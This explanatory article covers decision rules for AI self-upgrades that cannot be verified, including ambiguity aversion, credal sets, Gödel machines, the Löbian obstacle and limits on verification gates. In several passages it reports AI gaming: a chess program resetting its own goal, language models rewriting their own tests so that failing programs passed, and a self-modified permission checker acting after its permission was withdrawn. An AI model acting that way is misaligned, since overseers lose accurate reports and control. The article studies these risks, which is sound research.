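# Ambiguity aversion, maximin and minimax regret for self-upgrades that cannot be verified

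## What is an upgrade that an agent cannot check?

A self-upgrade is a change that an agent makes to its own program, beliefs or decision procedure in order to perform better. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most of the examples below are computer programs, but a person considering an irreversible operation on their own brain faces a similar choice. Many self-upgrades are easy to check. For example, a program can time a new search routine on old data and keep whichever routine is faster. Others are unverifiable, meaning that before adopting them the agent can neither prove them sound nor give a well-founded probability that they are. Better testing cannot solve this problem entirely, because Moser, Frolov and colleagues proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

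An agent that refuses all such upgrades may lose a great deal, but accepting a bad one may ruin it. Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain.

### Replacing the part that decides

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models the decision formally. A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has done and observed so far to its next action. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with the name of the policy it will follow from the next step on. To stay as it is, the agent names its present policy again. If it names a different one, the new policy determines every later action, including the choice of later policies. The model covers both a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its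 computer.

Some upgrades change the agent's goals. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to reset its own goal, so that every position counts as a perfect success. They conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current goals. Every number below follows the same convention, so a successor does not count as successful just because it rates itself highly.

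Keeping a copy of the old version does not guarantee that an agent can reverse a bad upgrade. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check permissions before acting. One rewrite saved time by storing the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when a version number changed. It passed every test. Then the experimenters added a new kind of permission, which someone further up the chain could withdraw without changing that number, and the faster program kept acting after its permission had been withdrawn. In 22 of 48 runs, the selection procedure kept an unsafe program to the end because it still ranked programs by their old scores, even though each of those runs had a correct program in its archive. When the experimenters re-scored the archives under the new conditions, all 22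 failures disappeared on the original tests, though a few unsafe programs still turned up on independently written tests. Recovery therefore depended on something outside the failed program re-scoring the archive with current tests. An agent that has rewritten the part that would do this re-scoring cannot count on recovery.

The agent would also judge the result with the part it has changed. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models ten rounds each to improve programs that play five Atari games, and let the models rewrite the tests along with the programs. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 did worse than random play on a hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest got full marks on the model's own tests but scored 0 points, where random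 play scores about 68.

In that experiment, the language models' measuring instrument drifted but their judgment did not change, so an agent that upgrades its own judgment would have less to rely on. A hidden audit outside the models' control improved the results considerably, and an agent with access to such an audit can check its upgrade as far as the audit allows. The difficult case is an upgrade for which no such audit exists or none is conclusive.

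Whether capable systems would take such a step is an open question. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because an improved system threatens its unimproved original much as a smarter-than-human system threatens humans. Even an agent without this worry about successful upgrades faces the decision problem here, because the upgrade may fail.

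### Utility, credence and expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Only differences between utilities matter, so the zero point can be chosen for convenience. If making no change counts as 0, an outcome of +20 is twice as large an improvement as one of +10.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent with a credence of 0.25 in rain has a credence of 0.75 in no rain, because the credences in a complete list of exclusive possibilities add up to 1.

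The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence that the option will lead to each one. An option with a 0.75 chance of +4 and a 0.25 chance of −8 has an expected utility of 3 − 2 = +1. According to expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, an agent ought to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The utilities already reflect how much each outcome matters, so disasters get no extra weight.

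### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

To apply this theory to an upgrade, the agent needs a credence that the upgrade will fail, and it may have no basis for one. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the chooser knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with insurance. Under uncertainty, the chooser doesn't know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. Economists now use "Knightian uncertainty" or "ambiguity" for situations where an agent has no well-founded single probability. Installing a patch that ten thousand similar machines already have is a case of risk, but an agent's first rewrite of its own method of reasoning is a case of uncertainty because there are no earlier cases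 to count.

Knight did not think the distinction should affect a person who faces one isolated choice. Such a person turns an opinion into a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and treats it like any other probability. Knight added that intelligent people hardly ever regard a choice as wholly isolated, except when it stakes their whole fortune or life. A self-upgrade that might ruin the agent looks like such a choice, so on Knight's account the agent might as well put a probability on the upgrade's success and act on it.

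### Ellsberg's urn

Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described a choice in which many people do not behave as if they had assigned a probability to each outcome. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The chooser picks between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

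| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very frequently prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Both choices look sensible, since each favors the bet with known odds. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls, while bet II wins on anywhere from 0 to 60. Bet IV wins on exactly 60, while bet III wins on anywhere from 30 to 90.

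Yet no assignment of probabilities to the three colors makes both choices maximize expected utility. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and let $100 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0. The expected utilities of the four bets are then r, b, r + y and b + y. Preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, which contradicts the first requirement. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the choices either. With only two prizes, anyone who prefers $100 to $0 maximizes expected utility by taking the bet more likely to win.

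The pattern breaks an axiom that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Raising both payments to $100 turns them into bets III and IV, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. Ellsberg found that some thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing the conflict.

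Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning, but experimenters have often seen the same pattern since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes it as robust among many subjects but by no means universal, and rarer in some experiments than people usually assume.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that these choices are nonetheless a mistake. In ordinary life, somebody who offers a bet on hidden odds may have arranged the odds, so wariness is sensible, and people carry the habit into a laboratory where nobody can rig anything. On this view, ambiguity aversion, the preference for options with known probabilities over comparable options with unknown ones, is a sound response to a possible opponent and an error otherwise. How far the objection applies to self-upgrades depends on where the upgrade comes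 from. If it came from a vendor, or from an automated search that selects for whatever passes the agent's tests, the odds may well be rigged and wariness is reasonable. If the agent wrote the upgrade itself and nothing was pushing it toward acceptance, the objection applies in full.

### Credal sets

People who make Ellsberg's choices take probability into account. If they looked only at the worst payoff, they would be indifferent within each pair, since all four bets can pay nothing. They know that the chance of red is exactly 1/3, but not how black and yellow share the other 2/3. Ellsberg therefore described their information as the set of all distributions that fit it, in which black has any probability q from 0 to 2/3 and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − q.

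Such a range is what the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set, the set of probability functions that an agent regards as admissible. It replaces a single probability function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. An option then has a range of expected utilities, one for each member. With the utilities used above, bet I is worth 1/3 and bet IV is worth 2/3 to every member. Depending on the member, bet II is worth between 0 and 2/3, and bet III is worth between 1/3 and 1.

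An agent could average the committee's opinions into one number. Ellsberg granted, for the sake of discussion, that a person can always do this. But the person can still ask how much to rely on that number, and Ellsberg insisted that the answer concerns the amount and reliability of the evidence and is not another probability to include in the average. Levi went further. In a 1985 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that refusing to name a number may express "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence makes any single number arbitrary. Much of the disagreement about decision rules is over whether such a judgment should change what an agent does, or only how confident it feels while doing it.

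### The standard case

A small numerical example, the standard case, contains most of the difficulty. An agent can adopt an unverifiable upgrade or refuse it. Refusing leaves everything as it is and is worth 0. A sound upgrade is worth +10 and a failed one −90, both measured by the utility function the agent has before it decides. If p is the probability of failure, the expected utility of upgrading is

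10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p.

Each additional percentage point of failure probability lowers the expected utility of upgrading by one unit. Upgrading and refusing have equal expected utility at the break-even probability, p = 0.10. This probability depends only on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Here the loss is nine times the gain, so success must be nine times as probable as failure to break even.

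The agent's evidence puts p between 0.01 and 0.15 but gives no good reason to pick one value in that range. The agent's credal set therefore contains a probability function for each value in the range.

| Failure probability p | Expected utility of upgrading |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9 |
| 0.05 | +5 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | −5 |

The committee members disagree about whether the upgrade is worth having because the break-even probability lies inside the range. If the evidence had confined p to values between 0.01 and 0.08, they would all have put the value of upgrading above zero and disagreed only about how far above.

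The standard case is like an urn of 100 balls, of which at least 1 and at most 15 are black. The agent may draw one ball or decline, and it cannot find out how many are black. It loses 90 if it draws a black ball and gains 10 if it draws any other.

The figures are stipulated to keep the arithmetic easy. They also make the agent's problem easier, since it knows exactly how good success and how bad failure would be, and is unsure only of the probability. They treat ruin as a finite loss of moderate size, but anyone who thinks ruin is much worse can use a larger loss. Raising the loss from 90 to 990 lowers the break-even probability to 0.01, the bottom of the agent's range.

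Decision rules give different answers in the standard case. Some weight the outcomes by a single probability, and others evaluate each option by its worst possible outcome. Others compare each option with the best the agent could have done, or rely on what holds under every admissible probability.

### Accepting an upgrade and changing the rule

Deciding whether to accept an upgrade is different from deciding whether to change the rule for accepting upgrades. The two are easy to confuse because an agent's decision rule is part of its program. Suppose an agent's current rule is to refuse in the standard case. The agent could follow that rule, or it could rewrite the rule so that it accepts. Rewriting the rule would also be a self-upgrade, and it would affect every upgrade the agent considers afterwards.

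In the model of Everitt and colleagues, replacing a search routine and replacing a decision rule have the same form, since in both the agent names a new policy. But after installing a faulty search routine, the agent still has the decision rule with which it could reject the next faulty routine, whereas a faulty decision rule replaces the standard itself. The agent also needs a rule for choosing among decision rules, and it starts with only the one it is thinking of replacing.

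## Why might the chance of failure have no reliable estimate?

An agent needs to estimate an upgrade's chance of failure only when it cannot prove the upgrade sound. The strictest policy avoids the need for an estimate by accepting only upgrades that come with a proof.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. The program starts with one routine that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function that penalizes computing time. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring more utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds both, the new program takes over and may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

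If the system leaves its code alone, it also keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching is better must therefore account for the value of waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the original searcher.

Requiring proof makes the machine miss some improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some good rewrites however long it searches. With limited time and memory, it must also ignore those whose proofs it cannot find soon enough. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because he thinks humans could not do much about an unprovable rewrite either, but people often accept changes without proof when the evidence favors them. In the standard case, a Gödel machine whose axioms did not settle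 p would keep its old code, even if p was 0.01.

A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof-based agent must assume a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible environments, before it observes anything. The book argues that because this prior is arbitrary, proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection is weaker for changes that hardly involve the environment. For example, a proof that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one depends on little beyond the hardware working properly.

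### The Löbian obstacle

Proof is harder to get when the upgraded program will itself reason and act on its conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. The agent is considering a successor that follows the same policy and also uses T but thinks faster. The agent cannot check all the successor's actions in advance. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. So the agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Since the successor also uses T, the agent must prove in T, for every statement φ, that if T proves φ, then φ is true.

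Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system T cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The theorem states that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T already proves φ. If T could prove this conditional for every statement φ, it could prove it for 0 = 1. T would then also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so over a long series of upgrades the agent would be able to prove less and less. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a self-modifying machine cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it uses before the change. The problem is easier if the new part can only think and not act, for example because the machine is allowed to rewrite only some of its code.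 But that restriction excludes upgrades to the part that makes decisions.

The obstacle blocks one kind of proof, but it does not make the successor dangerous, and an agent that reasons with probabilities may not need that proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents. They sketch conditions under which an expected-utility maximizer sees no advantage in modifying itself, though one of their results assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Soares and Fallenstein are more cautious and report that many similar obstacles reappeared in early probabilistic logics. In either case, an agent that gives up on proof needs a probability instead.

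### A program that defies the gate

Many systems use an automatic gate, a procedure that compares a candidate program with the current one and always finishes by either accepting or rejecting the candidate. Tests and automated reviewers are examples. Moser and colleagues prove in four steps that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

1. Give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 when run on the input 0. Otherwise, including when it never stops, give it a score of 0. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than the current program. Let the current program output 0, so that its score is 0.
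2. Suppose that a perfect gate exists.
3. Write a candidate that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The candidate always stops because the gate does.
4. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. Either way, the gate is not perfect.

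The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some program scores higher than another.

Randomizing the gate does not help. If a randomized gate gave the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on every candidate, one could run it on every possible sequence of coin tosses, calculate its exact probability of accepting, and accept whenever that probability was at least one half. This would be a perfect deterministic gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate secret makes the defiant program harder to write, but the program still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a purely computable procedure.

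A guarantee is possible again if the gate has a fixed number of candidates and runs each for at most T steps. It can then test them all and find an improvement whenever one exists, as measured by performance within T steps. The defiant program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the program runs out of time and scores 0.

But the measured score can now drift away from the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each new program solves one more task quickly and fails one more task altogether. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

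| Updates accepted | Solved within the time limit (measured score) | Solved only after the limit | Never solved | Solved eventually (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score keeps rising, so the gate accepts every update even though the true score falls by half. No program in the series tries to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit because these would reveal the loss.

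### What undecidability leaves open

These theorems rule out a perfect gate, but a useful one may still exist. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad upgrade. Neither does a gate that accepts only upgrades with a valid proof, as long as its proof system is sound, and this gate lets some upgrades through. It still misses infinitely many improvements, partly because proving that a candidate beats a program that never stops requires proving that the old program never stops, and no sound proof system can do this for every such program. How much this matters depends on which upgrades the agent wants. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models is a reason to reconsider self-modifications that carry their own proofs. Better proof search would reduce the number of unverifiable upgrades, though not to zero.

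The theorems also do not make the probability of a particular failure unknowable. They concern a single procedure that must be right about every possible program, and many programs are easy to judge. Even when a program is hard to judge, an agent may be able to estimate its chance of failure reliably from the record of many comparable upgrades. Undecidability therefore explains why an agent cannot be certain about every upgrade, but if the agent also has no reliable estimate of the chance of failure, the cause must lie in its evidence.

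### A limited budget for mistakes

A gate that classifies upgrades by their features will sometimes accept a bad one, and these mistakes add up over a long series of upgrades. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep its total risk finite while continuing to accept good upgrades forever. When good and bad upgrades look partly alike, a gate strict enough to stop nearly all the bad ones also stops nearly all the good ones. Scrivens proves that if the chance of accepting a bad upgrade falls fast enough, for example in proportion to 1/n² at the nth step, the expected number of good upgrades accepted is also finite.

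In one calculation, the gate reviews a million proposals, and its chances of accepting a bad change must total no more than 1 across all of them. If good and bad changes differ moderately, the best classifier accepts about 87 of a million good changes. A gate that could prove half of the good changes safe would accept 500,000.

The main theorem assumes that good and bad changes overlap in the features the gate measures, that their distributions stay the same over time, and that changes vary continuously, as the weights of a neural network do. It may not cover rewrites of source code, then, and it does not cover some slower schedules for reducing the risk. Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts only changes small enough for a mathematical bound to guarantee safety in a fixed set of situations. In a trial on the language model GPT-2, with an estimated bound, all 50 sampled changes within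 the permitted distance were safe. The gate would have rejected the 100 sampled beyond that distance, although 92 of them were also safe.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests and show that a limit on lifetime errors does not by itself stop improvement. Improvement does stop if the evidence for each new candidate cannot exceed a fixed strength. A gate that can collect more evidence over time may avoid this.

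### Why the evidence may not settle p

Even an agent that knows its gate's error rates exactly may not know p, because p also depends on how many proposals are faulty. Suppose a gate accepts 90% of sound upgrades and 10% of faulty ones. If 10 of every 100 proposals are faulty, it accepts 81 sound upgrades and 1 faulty one, so an accepted upgrade fails with probability 1/82, or about 0.01. If 60 of every 100 are faulty, it accepts 36 sound upgrades and 6 faulty ones, and the probability is 6/42, or about 0.14. An agent that knows only that between 10% and 60% of proposals are faulty is almost exactly in the standard case.

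The agent could narrow the range by counting failures among similar upgrades. If the cases are independent, it would need 29 without a failure to rule out a failure probability of 0.10 or more at 95% confidence. The first upgrade of its kind has no earlier cases to count. The agent could use a broader class instead, such as all rewrites of its code or all rewrites that passed the gate, but each class may give a different failure frequency, and the data don't determine which one to use for this upgrade.

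Tests of the upgrade itself also provide evidence, but conditions in use may differ from those in the test. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It found one that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Away from those computers, the circuit would have had nothing to amplify, and repeating the test near them would not have exposed the flaw. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, argues more generally that a successor's better score does not establish an improvement in deployment. The agent also needs an independently justified limit on how far test results and deployment results can differ, and it may have no basis for setting one for a new kind of upgrade.

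The chance of failure is also hard to estimate when an upgrade changes the agent's judgment. The agent can run the new judge alongside the old one before adopting it and count how often they disagree. But an improved judge ought to disagree with the old one sometimes, and the agent can't tell from the count which of them is right. Lu adds that an agent cannot certify a learned judge with the same data it used to select successors, and that repeated agreement among the judge's verdicts is not evidence that they are correct.

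Finally, an agent usually considers an upgrade because it already looks good. If it tries many candidates and picks the one with the best score, part of that score is likely to be luck. In each of two rounds, Wu and colleagues trained three variants of an image classifier and tested the most promising one on fresh images. In the first round, the winner led its parent by 11.7 percentage points before the fresh test and by 11.9 in it. In the second, a lead of 0.43 points became a deficit of 0.02. The gate accepted the first winner and rejected the second.

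Fresh tests can therefore correct for luck in selection, but they require more comparisons. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a quick screening test alone led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. Adding a confirmation test eliminated these errors in all 2,000 runs but took about nine times as many comparisons. With a stricter standard of accuracy, screening alone made no errors, so the extra comparisons had no benefit.

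The guarantee behind these tests holds only if the objective is fixed, the samples are valid and the upgrade cannot alter the evaluator. It limits the chance of adopting a change that does not raise the average score, but it does not limit the size of the loss. An upgrade could pass because it improves thousands of ordinary results and still carry a small, unmeasured chance of ruin.

### Forming a credence anyway

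A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, can accept all of this and still give a probability of failure. The agent can also assign probabilities to the unknown share of faulty proposals and the unknown gap between tests and deployment. It can be uncertain whether the upgrade will fail even though the upgrade's code already determines the answer. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the machine and still be unsure where the ball will come out, because working it out would take too long.

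*Logical Induction* (2016) presents a procedure for assigning probabilities to such logical questions and improving them with further thought. Roughly speaking, conditional on the procedure later giving a claim a probability above 95%, its current probability for the claim is at least 95%. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for proof systems. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a similar self-trust may be possible for heuristic estimates, which later arguments can overturn.

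These results support the Bayesian's claim that an agent can reason about its own future conclusions without paradox, but they are less useful for estimating p. Logical induction's guarantees hold in the long run and apply to a single procedure that keeps running. A self-upgrade may replace that procedure, and a ruinous upgrade leaves no time to correct the estimate.

The agent can have a credence that the upgrade will fail, but Bayesians and their critics disagree about whether it should act on that credence. A Bayesian holds that it should, because the agent has to choose and the credence reflects everything it knows. A critic, following Levi, replies that any such number may be arbitrary given the evidence.

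## What does expected utility advise?

To decide whether to upgrade, a Bayesian agent only has to check whether its credence that the upgrade will fail is above or below a threshold.

### The break-even rule

Let G be the gain from a sound upgrade and L the loss from a failed one, both measured from a status quo worth 0. If the upgrade fails with probability p, its expected utility is

G(1 − p) − Lp = G − (G + L)p.

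This is positive when p is below the break-even probability, G/(G + L), which is 0.10 in the standard case.

An agent that doesn't know p can spread its credence over the possible values. The expected utility of upgrading is then the average of G − (G + L)p over that spread. The formula is linear in p, so the average depends only on the mean of p. If the mean is m, the expected utility is G − (G + L)m, so the agent should upgrade if m is below G/(G + L) and refuse if m is above it.

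Uncertainty about p therefore doesn't affect a single decision unless it changes the mean of p. Suppose one agent knows from a long record that p is 0.08, while another thinks every value from 0.01 to 0.15 equally likely. Both have a mean of 0.08, so both value the upgrade at +2 and should accept it.

Over a series of decisions, the spread does matter, and it can raise the chance of survival. Suppose ten upgrades share the same p and a single failure ends the series. The chance of surviving all ten is about 43% if p is known to be 0.08, but about 47% if p is unknown and spread evenly over the range, because the low values of p raise that chance by more than the high values reduce it.

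### Different priors, different verdicts

The evidence in the standard case fixes the range of p but not its mean. The mean depends on the agent's prior, here its distribution of credence over the values of p before any further evidence. Three priors that fit the evidence equally well give these results:

| Prior over p | Mean of p | Expected utility of upgrading | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.08 | +2 | Upgrade |
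| Log-uniform from 0.01 to 0.15 | about 0.052 | about +4.8 | Upgrade |
| 80% on 0.15 and 20% on 0.01 | 0.122 | −2.2 | Refuse |

A log-uniform prior gives equal credence to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so 0.01 to 0.02 gets as much as 0.05 to 0.10, which favors small values. The last prior might belong to an agent that thinks the upgrade is either fault-prone or very safe, and probably fault-prone. Other priors on the same range can produce any value from −5 to +9.

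This dependence is quite general. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, points out that once the losses, the data and the way the data arise are specified, the choice among options that no alternative beats in every case depends only on the prior. Jaynes hoped to remove the arbitrariness by requiring that two people with the same information assign the same prior. His main tool was the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits the information.

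When all we know about a quantity is that it lies between two bounds, the principle doesn't settle how to spread credence over it. Jaynes shows that it returns whatever measure of "evenly spread" one started with. An agent could spread its credence evenly over p, or over 1/p, the average number of such upgrades per failure, which runs from about 7 to 100. The second choice gives a mean failure probability of about 0.029 and makes the upgrade worth about +7.1. If the agent instead applies the principle directly to the two outcomes, success and failure, the principle selects the most even split that the range allows. That is a failure probability of 0.15, at which the agent should refuse the upgrade.

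Jaynes, following an earlier proposal by Harold Jeffreys, gives a principled argument for the log-uniform prior in some problems. Suppose two observers know nothing about how fast a process runs, and their watches run at different speeds. They are equally ignorant, so they should have the same prior for the rate, and only the log-uniform prior keeps the same form whichever watch is used. But the chance of failure per upgrade doesn't depend on how fast a watch runs, so this argument gives the agent no reason to prefer the log-uniform prior in the standard case.

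Savage accepted that reasonable people with the same evidence may have different priors. On that view, two agents can rationally disagree about whether to accept the upgrade.

Expected utility's advice can be sensitive to a credence in ordinary decisions as well as self-upgrades, and this is not in itself a defect. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, describes a patient who has one of two illnesses and must pick one of two medicines. The first medicine is worth 9 if the patient has illness 1 and 3 if it is illness 2. The second is worth 0 and 10 respectively. With a 40% credence in illness 1, the medicines have expected utilities of 5.4 and 6, so the patient should take the second. At 44%, the first would be better. Few people would object to this sensitivity if the 40% came from good medical statistics. In the standard case, the problem is that the agent has no comparable evidence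 for its credence.

### Good's theorem

An agent in this position would like more evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an expected-utility maximizer never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through Savage's 1954 book and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

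The proof compares two ways of choosing. Suppose the observation has result k with probability P(k), and let V(a, k) be the expected utility of option a given result k.

1. Without the observation, the agent must pick one option to cover every result. The best it can get is the maximum over a of Σ P(k)V(a, k).
2. With the observation, it can pick the best option for each result separately. It then gets Σ P(k) × (the maximum over a of V(a, k)).
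3. For any result, the option chosen with knowledge of it is worth at least as much as the one the agent would have chosen blind. The second sum is therefore at least as large as the first, and it is larger unless a single option is best whatever the result.

Suppose a free test would tell the agent the exact value of p. Under the uniform prior, p is below 0.10 with probability 9/14. In that case the agent upgrades and gains 4.5 on average. Otherwise it refuses and gets 0. The test therefore raises the expected utility of the decision from 2 to 4.5 × 9/14, or about 2.9. If running the test reduced utility, the agent should still run it as long as the loss was less than about 0.9.

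The test also raises the value of the decision under the other priors, from about 4.8 to about 5.2 under the log-uniform prior and from 0 to 1.8 under the 80/20 prior, where the agent would otherwise refuse the upgrade. Agents that disagree about the upgrade can therefore agree to run the test first. This is the most useful advice from expected utility theory in the standard case, because it does not depend on which of these priors the agent holds. An ambiguity-averse agent, by contrast, may turn down even free information.

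Learning p does not reveal whether the upgrade will fail. Under the uniform prior, the upgrade still fails 5.5% of the time on average after an encouraging result. A test that revealed the outcome would make the decision worth 9.2, but it would also make the upgrade verifiable.

Good's proof assumes that the agent revises its credences by the standard rules of probability and keeps maximizing expected utility, and that the observation doesn't change the chances it is meant to reveal. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. The philosopher Wheeler describes a common Bayesian reply that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning.

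The assumptions can fail for self-upgrades. If the agent tests a new judgment module by running it inside itself for a day, it may no longer revise its credences soundly when it reads the result. Testing the module in an isolated copy avoids that problem, but the test conditions may differ from those in use.

### Putting caution into the utilities

Once the agent has run every practical test, it still has to choose, and defenders of expected utility stress that refusing the upgrade is also a choice. An agent that refuses in the standard case acts like an expected-utility maximizer with a mean of 0.10 or more, and it gives up a likely gain. They argue that since any choice implies some weighing of the possibilities, the agent should do the weighing openly. Jaynes adds that Abraham Wald set out to rebuild statistics without the supposed mistakes of Bayes, but the mathematics led back to Bayes'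 theorem as the only consistent way of bringing information into a decision. Pettigrew also shows that an agent who uses expected utility theory, at least in Savage's version, to choose among decision theories will choose expected utility theory.

Maximizing expected utility allows for caution, because the utilities already reflect how bad a loss would be. Someone may refuse a coin toss that pays $1,100 or costs $1,000, even though it gains $50 on average, because losing the rent money would hurt more than the winnings would help. If accepting the upgrade at +2 seems rash, −90 may understate how bad ruin is. Raising the loss to 190 lowers the break-even probability to 0.05, and the agent then refuses under all three priors in the table.

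A Bayesian can also allow for faults that nobody has imagined. Suppose the agent has the uniform prior but gives 5% credence to its whole analysis, including the range for p, having missed something important. If it has, the agent considers failure as likely as success. Its overall probability of failure is 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.101, just enough to make it refuse the upgrade. Likewise, an agent that suspects someone has rigged the upgrade can raise its probability of failure without changing its decision rule.

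But these adjustments only make the agent more cautious about losses. They do not reproduce ambiguity aversion, the caution about unknown probabilities that the critics want. Consider an agent that would accept an upgrade with a failure probability known to be 0.08 and refuse one whose failure probability is unknown but has a mean of 0.08. The two upgrades have the same expected utility whatever the loss is, so treating ruin as worse lowers both by the same amount and cannot justify accepting one and refusing the other.

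A defender of expected utility would answer that ignorance deserves no separate penalty. If −90 correctly measures how bad failure is, then failing after a well-understood gamble is no better than failing after a poorly understood one. This seems right about the outcomes, but it leaves open whether the agent was justified in using a mean of 0.08.

### How firmly to hold a credence

The philosopher of science John Norton argues that precise probabilities are legitimate only where the facts are precise enough to support them. Where they are not, the results may be artefacts of the method. Norton finds this problem as early as Pierre-Simon Laplace's calculation of the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior over every chance of success from 0 to 1. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2).

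An agent that applied this rule to its upgrades would give the first one a failure probability of 1/2, based on no evidence. In the standard case, it would start accepting upgrades after nine sound ones, when that probability falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. The 95% confidence standard used earlier would require 29 sound upgrades. This rule requires fewer because of its prior.

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised a related question in a 1921 passage that Torsell quotes. He asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, people should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing" but thought that the completeness of the information did seem relevant to practical decisions.

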